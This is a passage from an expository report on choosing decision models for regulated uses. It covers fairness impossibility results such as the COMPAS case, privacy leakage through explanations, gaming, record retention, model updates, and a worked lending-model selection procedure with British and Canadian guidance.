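The evidence for the alternative is still limited. The main example is a system that detects intruders in computer networks. A structured model chooses what to do, and a language model writes the report. On held-out attacks, 91% of the system's alarms were correct, and it found 87% of the attacks. Vandeventer and colleagues compared it with other graph-based detectors, so the figures don't show that a language model would have decided worse. They acknowledge that the system doesn't fully meet their own definition. All three are affiliated with a company that develops such systems,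 so they have a commercial interest.

The paper's regulatory argument has a gap too. For banks, it relies on the 2011 American guidance, which regulators had replaced five months earlier. And a requirement for traceable, reproducible results doesn't necessarily call for a new class of model, because by the paper's own account, traditional single-purpose quantitative models often have these properties already.

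### The case for testing and human responsibility

The opposing view is that an office should judge a language model by its results and hold a person responsible for each decision. London's argument about medicine supports this, since careful testing can show that something works before anyone can explain how. The office could compare the model with expert decisions on several thousand past files, measure its errors for different groups, and give every applicant a right of appeal. As with the tablets, the office can still get a valid estimate of the error rate when results vary between runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues that deterministic output shouldn't be a goal at all.

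Caseworkers don't always reach the same decision on the same case either, and their stated reasons aren't always reliable. Zhou and colleagues mention the view in social psychology that people have to infer the causes of their own behaviour. A rule that required exact repetition and proven faithfulness from every decision-maker would disqualify many people.

This is a fair objection to holding models to a standard that nobody else meets. But the alternative depends on good test results, and the results on *InsClaimBench* fall well short of what an insurer could accept without checking. It also depends on the person doing the checking, and the clinicians who followed biased AI advice show how easily that can fail. A model's odd idea about Saturday jobs can also affect every file in the office, not just one caseworker's.

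The case is strongest for approvals, where the applicant has nothing to contest and the office bears the cost of a mistake, unless it later reclaims the money. An applicant who is refused can't work out what to challenge from a low average error rate. An office could therefore let a well-tested model approve claims and send every other file to a caseworker without revealing what the model concluded.

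## Where the requirements conflict, and how a choice is made

A requirement that makes a model safer or easier to check usually costs something. In the eight cases, the costs fell in different places:

| Case | Requirement | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia triage | An expert can read and correct the model | Perhaps a little accuracy |
| Clinical software | A clinician can review the basis of a recommendation | The exemption, if the decision is urgent |
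| Credit refusals | The lender gives specific and accurate reasons | Some privacy, and some protection against fraud |
| Passenger screening and French public decisions | People set the criteria in advance | Slower correction of wrong matches |
| Drug manufacturing | The model is static and deterministic | Slower repairs, and no language models in critical work |
| Industrial safety | The evidence matches the model's role | Needless stops, if a simpler device takes over |
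| Collision avoidance | Exact properties have a proof | Slightly worse performance, if the system rounds its inputs |
| Language models | Outputs are repeatable and stated reasons are true | Speed, and the convenience of a vendor's server |

How to respond to a conflict between requirements depends on its cause. Some conflicts follow from arithmetic, so no engineer can remove them and someone has to decide which requirement to relax. Others come from a particular technique and may shrink if someone develops a better one. Still others exist only because checking a change takes time.

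### Fairness requirements that contradict each other

Some American courts use software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that one such tool, COMPAS, was biased. Among people who did not reoffend, it rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true, because when one group reoffends more often, a tool whose ratings are equally reliable for both groups will have different error rates for each.

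Her argument links four quantities:

- the *base rate* p, the share of a group who reoffend
- *precision*, the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend
- the *miss rate*, the share of reoffenders with a low-risk rating
- the *false-positive rate*, the share of people who don't reoffend but have a high-risk rating

> false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

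If precision and the miss rate are the same in two groups but the base rate differs, the false-positive rates must differ too. Here is an example with 1,000 people in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 350 of 500 | 140 of 200 |
| Other people with a high-risk rating | 150 of 500 | 60 of 800 |
| Precision | 350/500 = 0.7 | 140/200 = 0.7 |
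| Miss rate | 150/500 = 0.3 | 60/200 = 0.3 |
| False-positive rate | 150/500 = 0.30 | 60/800 = 0.075 |

A person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating in Group A as in Group B. If that rating adds 12 months to a sentence, people in Group A who will not reoffend will serve an average of 2.7 months more. In the COMPAS data, the reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

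Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give a probability. They considered three conditions: a score of 70% should mean a 70% chance of reoffending in each group, reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't reoffend. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The proof holds for any method of scoring, so replacing an opaque model with a readable one or a human judge doesn't remove the conflict.

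The best guide to this choice is what happens to people with a high rating. If they go to prison for longer, false positives do serious harm. If they get extra support, a false positive may do little harm, and missing someone who needs the support may matter more. Some ways of acting on the choice are also illegal in some fields. For example, a developer could equalise false-positive rates by setting a different cut-off for each race, but an American lender who did this would be illegally treating applicants differently because of race.

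### How large the fairness conflict has to be

A more accurate model makes the conflict smaller. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an equation for models whose scores are right on average across both groups together:

> miscalibration within groups + imbalance across groups = mean squared error × (Group A's share of reoffenders − its share of everyone else)

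The two terms on the left are weighted measures of how far a model departs from the three conditions. The mean squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0). In the example above, Group A makes up 500 of the 700 reoffenders and 500 of the 1,300 other people, a difference in share of about 0.33. If the model's error is 0.20, the two terms, one for each kind of unfairness, add up to 0.066. If the error falls to 0.15, they add up to 0.049.

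An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only exchange one kind of unfairness for another. A rule that excludes the most accurate model, for instance because nobody can interpret it, may make the fairness conflict worse. But the equation concerns net amounts, so unfairness in one direction can cancel unfairness in the other, and a smaller total doesn't guarantee that a model is fairer on the measure a court cares about.

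Small tolerances can also help. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023) found that slightly relaxing the requirements admits a large set of models. The tolerance needed depends on the gap between the base rates, so this finding is compatible with the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that even nearly meeting their three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

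Suppose a regulator allows the two groups to differ by up to five percentage points on each measure. With the COMPAS base rates, a tool could have a precision of 70% and a miss rate of 35% for Black defendants, and 65% and 30% for white defendants. The false-positive rates would then be 29% and 24%, so the tool would pass. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the same precision and miss rates would give false-positive rates of 28% and 9%, so the tool would fail.

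All of these results treat the base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that precision and error rates can both be equal across groups if people change their behaviour in response to the rule. Chouldechova's equation implies that an imperfect tool can achieve this only if the base rates have become equal too. This is a reason to study how a rule affects people's behaviour, but a court can't assume that the base rates will become equal.

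### Explanations that reveal the training data

The conflict between explanation and privacy depends much more on technique. Suppose a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease. Anyone who can establish that a neighbour's record was in the training data (*membership inference*) learns that the neighbour has the disease.

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) tested whether explanations make it easier for an attacker to work out whether a record was in a model's training data. Its main experiments used explanations that score each feature by how much a small change in it would move the output. Training tends to push the boundary between two answers away from the training records, so small changes to those records have little effect. An attacker can therefore guess that a record with unusually small scores was in the training data.

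Half of the records in each test came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack beat guessing on shopping records with 600 features and hospital stay records with 6,170, but not on two datasets with far fewer features, one about diabetic patients and one from a census.

*Overfitting*, or learning peculiarities of the training data that don't apply to new cases, seems to explain much of the difference. The hospital-stay model classified 98% of its training records correctly but only 52% of new ones, while the census model scored 85% on both. A lender whose model uses 20 factors and does as well on new applicants as on its training data is therefore probably less exposed to this attack.

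Readable explanations are not always safer. Shokri and colleagues also studied explanations that show the training records with the most influence on a decision. With enough queries, an attacker could reconstruct almost all of a dataset with many features. Members of minority groups were at particular risk, because unusual records tend to have more influence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, reports that a readable model built to imitate an opaque one can leak more than the opaque model.

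Engineers can reduce these leaks. Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, attacked 15 explanation methods and found up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier work reported. They then limited extreme values in the explanations, added random noise or hid some of the values. This cut the leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost less than 3.3% of their usefulness on average. They tested only image classifiers, so the figures may differ for loans or medical records.

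Noise is also a poor fit for American credit notices, which must name the true principal reasons. In the earlier example of an opaque credit model, the late payment contributed 2.5 to the risk score and the high use of credit contributed 2.0. If a lender added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each figure, the two reasons would swap order about a quarter of the time. It would be better to calculate the contributions exactly and send only the names of the reasons, which reveal much less than a full list of numbers.

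### Explanations that help people cheat

An applicant who knows how a credit model works may change what it measures without becoming more likely to repay. She might move a credit card balance to a relative's account the day before she applies. *Strategic Classification* (2015) calls this *gaming* and notes that people often give it as a reason for keeping models secret, particularly in credit scoring. If enough applicants do it, the balance stops predicting repayment. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) describes how this can make the model less accurate.

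An explanation of how different data would have changed the result, which is the kind the CJEU suggested, gives a cheat more help than a notice that lists "use of credit limit" as the reason. For a loan, the more precise explanation may still be best, because most applicants will use it honestly. For a fraud detector that flags transfers above €900, it would let thieves work out that a transfer of €899 would avoid the flag.

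However, people can still game a secret rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that they try to work out the rule and then act on their best guess. A lender can often protect itself better by using facts that are hard to fake, such as three years of payment history rather than yesterday's balance.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that gaming justifies much less secrecy than organisations claim. They do not count it as gaming when an applicant does something that makes her more eligible, such as paying off a debt, or that helps her avoid an unjustified refusal. They also warn that an organisation may cite gaming or trade secrets to hide bias or careless design.

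Their solution is to disclose different things to different audiences, in stages. An organisation would first publish its error rates and how its decisions are distributed across groups, which nobody can use to game the system. Strong disparities would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the organisation could try to rebut. No regulator has tried this legal proposal, but it would give regulators an inexpensive first check. Chouldechova's equation implies that some honest organisations would also trigger the presumption, simply because the groups they serve have different base rates. That seems acceptable, since the disparity only leads to further questions.

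### Keeping records and deleting them

An auditor wants a complete record of every decision, but the GDPR requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and keep it no longer than necessary, and it gives people a right to have their data erased. Using a language model makes this conflict harder to resolve because its log contains whole documents. The log for the young woman who applied to Train & Earn would include details about her aunt, who was not an applicant.

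The legal conflict is smaller than it seems. The right to erasure doesn't apply to data that an organisation must keep under EU or national law, or that it needs for legal claims. In the US, Regulation B requires lenders to keep most records of consumer credit applications for 25 months. But an organisation can't keep everything indefinitely in case an auditor asks for it.

A sensible policy is to keep each record for as long as someone can contest the decision, then delete it. Until then, the organisation can store names separately from the data and log only the inputs the model used. A *hash*, a short code computed from a document, can later prove that nobody has altered the document, but the organisation still has to keep the document itself because it can't rerun a decision from a hash.

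Once the records are deleted, however, nobody can replay the decisions or discover that a group was treated badly five years earlier. Summary statistics by group can preserve some of that evidence, but only for questions somebody thought of in advance.

### Repairing a model that has to stay fixed

Freezing a model lets an auditor test the same version that people use. But if the model turns out to be dangerous, the organisation has to choose between running a version it knows is faulty and installing one that nobody has checked.

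The type of model affects how long the check takes. If the pneumonia team had found the asthma error in an additive model already in use, they could have redrawn one curve and confirmed in minutes that nothing else had changed. With a neural network, they would have had to repeat all the tests, because retraining can change every weight. Accuracy comparisons leave out this advantage of readable models.

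The FDA's answer for medical devices is the *predetermined change control plan*. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve these plans in December 2022. A manufacturer describes future changes when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without another application. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

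Suppose the maker of a sepsis alarm plans to retrain its network twice a year on new patients. It commits to releasing a new version only if it detects at least 85% of sepsis cases overall and does no worse than the previous version in any age group. Then a hospital buys new oxygen sensors that give slightly higher readings, and the alarm begins to miss patients. If the plan covers retraining for new sensors, the maker can retrain the network. If the best repair is to add a blood test as an input, and the plan doesn't mention one, the maker may need to submit a new application to the regulator.

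These plans therefore work best for changes somebody foresaw, but the most dangerous faults are often unexpected. They also remove only the wait for the regulator, so the maker still has to collect enough sepsis cases with the new sensors to test the repair, which could take months. If the maker keeps testing new versions on the same patients, one will eventually pass by luck, as in the tablet example.

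The organisation needs a safe way to stop using the model if an unexpected hazard appears. It could return to an earlier version, but only if an update introduced the fault. Otherwise it needs a simple scorecard or enough trained staff to take over. It needs to prepare and test this fallback before the model goes into use.

### What finance professionals put first

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 people in finance between April and November 2025 about how they handle such conflicts. The participants included bank managers, developers, consultants and software vendors, and all had worked with AI systems for at least six months. Each ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and explained the order. Two researchers analysed the transcripts separately and then combined their results.

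Most participants treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system must meet before anything else matters. Some ranked compliance low, but only because they took it for granted. Participants put ease of understanding first when they had to persuade someone else to use the results. One developer showed a business team a chart of Shapley values that nobody could follow, so he translated it into simple descriptions of how each factor worked. Some participants said they would give up a little accuracy for a model they could explain.

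Cost and speed were usually secondary, but this depended on the job. A developer was happy to leave a program running overnight, while financial crime investigators had to clear cases within one to three days.

The participants meant different things by accuracy. For a credit model they meant its error rate, and for a language model, whether its answer came from the source documents. "Accuracy first" can therefore mean that a system should predict well or that it shouldn't make things up, and these requirements may favour different models.

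The sample was small and mostly European, and the researchers recruited participants through their own network and referrals. They deliberately did not analyse the rankings statistically, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Two participants said that the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority don't allow opaque models in decision-making, but the central bank's guide to internal models is less strict.

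### A procedure for choosing

The interviews describe a sensible order, with conditions first and preferences afterwards. An organisation can turn it into a procedure:

1. List the requirements, and record the hazard or right behind each one.
2. Make an exclusion rule of every requirement that no other merit can compensate for. Give each rule a test, a threshold and a reason for the threshold.
3. Make the remaining requirements weighted criteria. Decide how to score each one and how much it counts.
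4. Date and store these decisions before anyone tests a model.
5. Test every candidate on the same unseen cases, and measure the current process as well.
6. Remove the candidates that fail an exclusion rule, then score the others.
7. Change each threshold and weight a little to see whether the winner changes.

The exclusion rules reject a model that gives applicants false reasons, however accurate it is. If every requirement were a weighted criterion, high accuracy could make up for the false reasons. The weights and thresholds are set before the tests because otherwise someone who already prefers a certain model could usually find weights that make it win.

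### Four candidates for a lending decision

The following example is invented. A lender is choosing between a scorecard, an additive model, a tree ensemble and a language model. It sets three exclusion rules:

- In 3,000 replayed decisions, there must be no mismatch.
- In 3,000 refusals, the four stated reasons must always pass the removal test, which means that replacing any other four factors would not lower the risk more.
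- Out of every 1,000 loans the model approves, no more than 45 may end in default.

The remaining models get a score from 0 to 10 on each of three weighted criteria. Accuracy counts for 50%. To score it, the lender subtracts the number of defaults from 50 and halves the result. Ease of review counts for 30%. The lender plants ten faults like the asthma rule in a copy of each model, and the score is the number its reviewers find in a day. Fairness counts for 20%. The lender measures how often the model refuses people who would have repaid in each of two groups, and subtracts the difference in percentage points from 10.

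| | Scorecard | Additive model | Tree ensemble | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatches in 3,000 replays | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Refusals that fail the removal test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 540 |
| Defaults per 1,000 approved loans | 46 | 41 | 38 | 44 |
| Planted faults found | 9 | 8 | 2 | Not tested |
| Gap between groups | 8 points | 6 points | 5 points | Not tested |
| Weighted score | 4.1 | 5.45 | 4.6 | None |

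The language model fails the first two rules, although the lender could still use it to read payslips and pass the figures to another model. The scorecard is ruled out because it has one default more than the limit allows. The tree ensemble passes the removal test because the lender's software tries every possible set of four factors before it writes a notice. Of the two remaining models, the additive model scores higher than the tree ensemble, 5.45 to 4.6.

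Now suppose the lender had chosen a different limit on defaults and left everything else the same:

| Most defaults allowed per 1,000 | Candidates left | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Scorecard, additive model, tree ensemble | Additive model |
| 45 | Additive model, tree ensemble | Additive model |
| 40 | Tree ensemble | Tree ensemble |
| 35 | None | None |

At a limit of 40, the tree ensemble is the only candidate left, so it wins regardless of the eight faults that reviewers missed. The weights matter much less than the limit. If the other two criteria keep their 3:2 ratio, accuracy would need a weight above 68% for the tree ensemble to beat the additive model.

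The lender should therefore examine the limit closely. If it tested each model on 10,000 approved loans, each measured default rate has a margin of error of about 4 per 1,000. The true rate could easily be below 40 for the additive model and above 40 for the tree ensemble, so a lender that applied a limit of 40 would be choosing between them based on a difference that may not exist. The lender also doesn't know whether the people it refused in the past would have repaid, much as the Pittsburgh team didn't know how hospital patients would have fared at home.

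When a threshold falls inside the margin of error, the lender can test more loans or use the weighted score to choose between the candidates on either side of the threshold. It should also decide which of these to do before testing.

### When no candidate passes

At a limit of 35, all four models fail. The lender should then review why it set that limit and how well its current process performs, because a limit that is simply raised until a model passes no longer excludes anything. If 47 of every 1,000 loans approved by the lender's own officers default, rejecting all four models keeps a process that is worse than any of them. Unless there was a strong reason for 35, the lender should correct the limit, record why, and test again on new data.

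This argument doesn't work for every rule. If no model could give accurate reasons for its refusals, the lender couldn't use a model to refuse applicants, even if its loan officers made more mistakes than the model. An applicant's right to reasons doesn't depend on how well the lender predicts defaults.

The lender can also limit the model's role. A model that fails as the sole decision-maker might pass if it only approves the clearest applications and leaves the others to an officer. In a factory, an independent device such as a light curtain can similarly reduce how much depends on the model. Another option is to build a better candidate, perhaps by adding useful data to the additive model. If none of this works, the lender should keep its current process.

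### British guidance and a Canadian proposal

Official guidance usually leaves out the thresholds and weights. *Task 3*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives advice on choosing a model that an organisation can explain. It starts with the field where the model will be used and the model's possible effect on people, then turns to technical questions.

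The next consideration is the type of data. For data about people's behaviour or social characteristics, the ICO advises organisations to prefer interpretable models and avoid opaque ones, because of the risk of discrimination. It gives the same advice for phone sensor data and social media posts that support decisions about individuals. It is more open to complex models for biological or physical data, but wants organisations to weigh safety and performance heavily when the stakes are high. This division has limits, because the pneumonia records were mostly medical measurements and still contained a dangerous pattern that came from human decisions.

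An organisation may use an opaque model if it has considered the risks, can manage them and can add suitable explanation tools. It should also document why it chose the model and record every update.

The invented lender uses payment histories, so the ICO's advice would favour the scorecard or the additive model. The tree ensemble could still be useful as a *challenger*, an opaque model that an organisation trains on the same data for comparison. From the comparison, the lender would learn that its choice may lead to about three extra defaults per 1,000 loans. If the comparison influences real decisions, the ICO expects the lender to explain the challenger to the same standard.

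The ICO also lists 11 techniques as broadly interpretable and four as broadly opaque, and warns that the number of inputs matters for some of them. One of the 11 is *k-nearest neighbours*, which judges an applicant by the most similar past cases. The method is easy to understand, but fully explaining a refusal would mean showing the applicant other people's records.

Canada's federal government grades its own automated systems by their impact, from Level I to Level IV, with stricter duties at higher levels. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, proposes adding the provinces' requirements to each level, so that an organisation can do one assessment instead of several. A Level III system, such as one that sorts visa applications, would need peer review under the federal rules. Depending on where and how an organisation uses it, a Level III system might also need an accountability framework for Ontario,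 a more detailed privacy assessment for Quebec and stricter accuracy checks for Alberta.

The levels resemble those used in industrial safety, where more serious consequences call for stronger evidence. They help decide how much testing a model needs, which the ICO's advice leaves fairly open, but the ICO gives more guidance on which type of model to choose. The Canadian proposal comes from a company that works in this field, and its examples are hypothetical, so there is no evidence yet that it saves time or prevents harm. Some of the duties it includes are not yet in effect because Ontario has not issued the regulations its AI rules depend on.

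Combining the duties of several governments works well when they all ask for more documents or tests, but not when one law requires an organisation to keep a record and another requires it to delete that record. The organisation then has to find out which law takes priority, and it can't determine this from a higher impact level.
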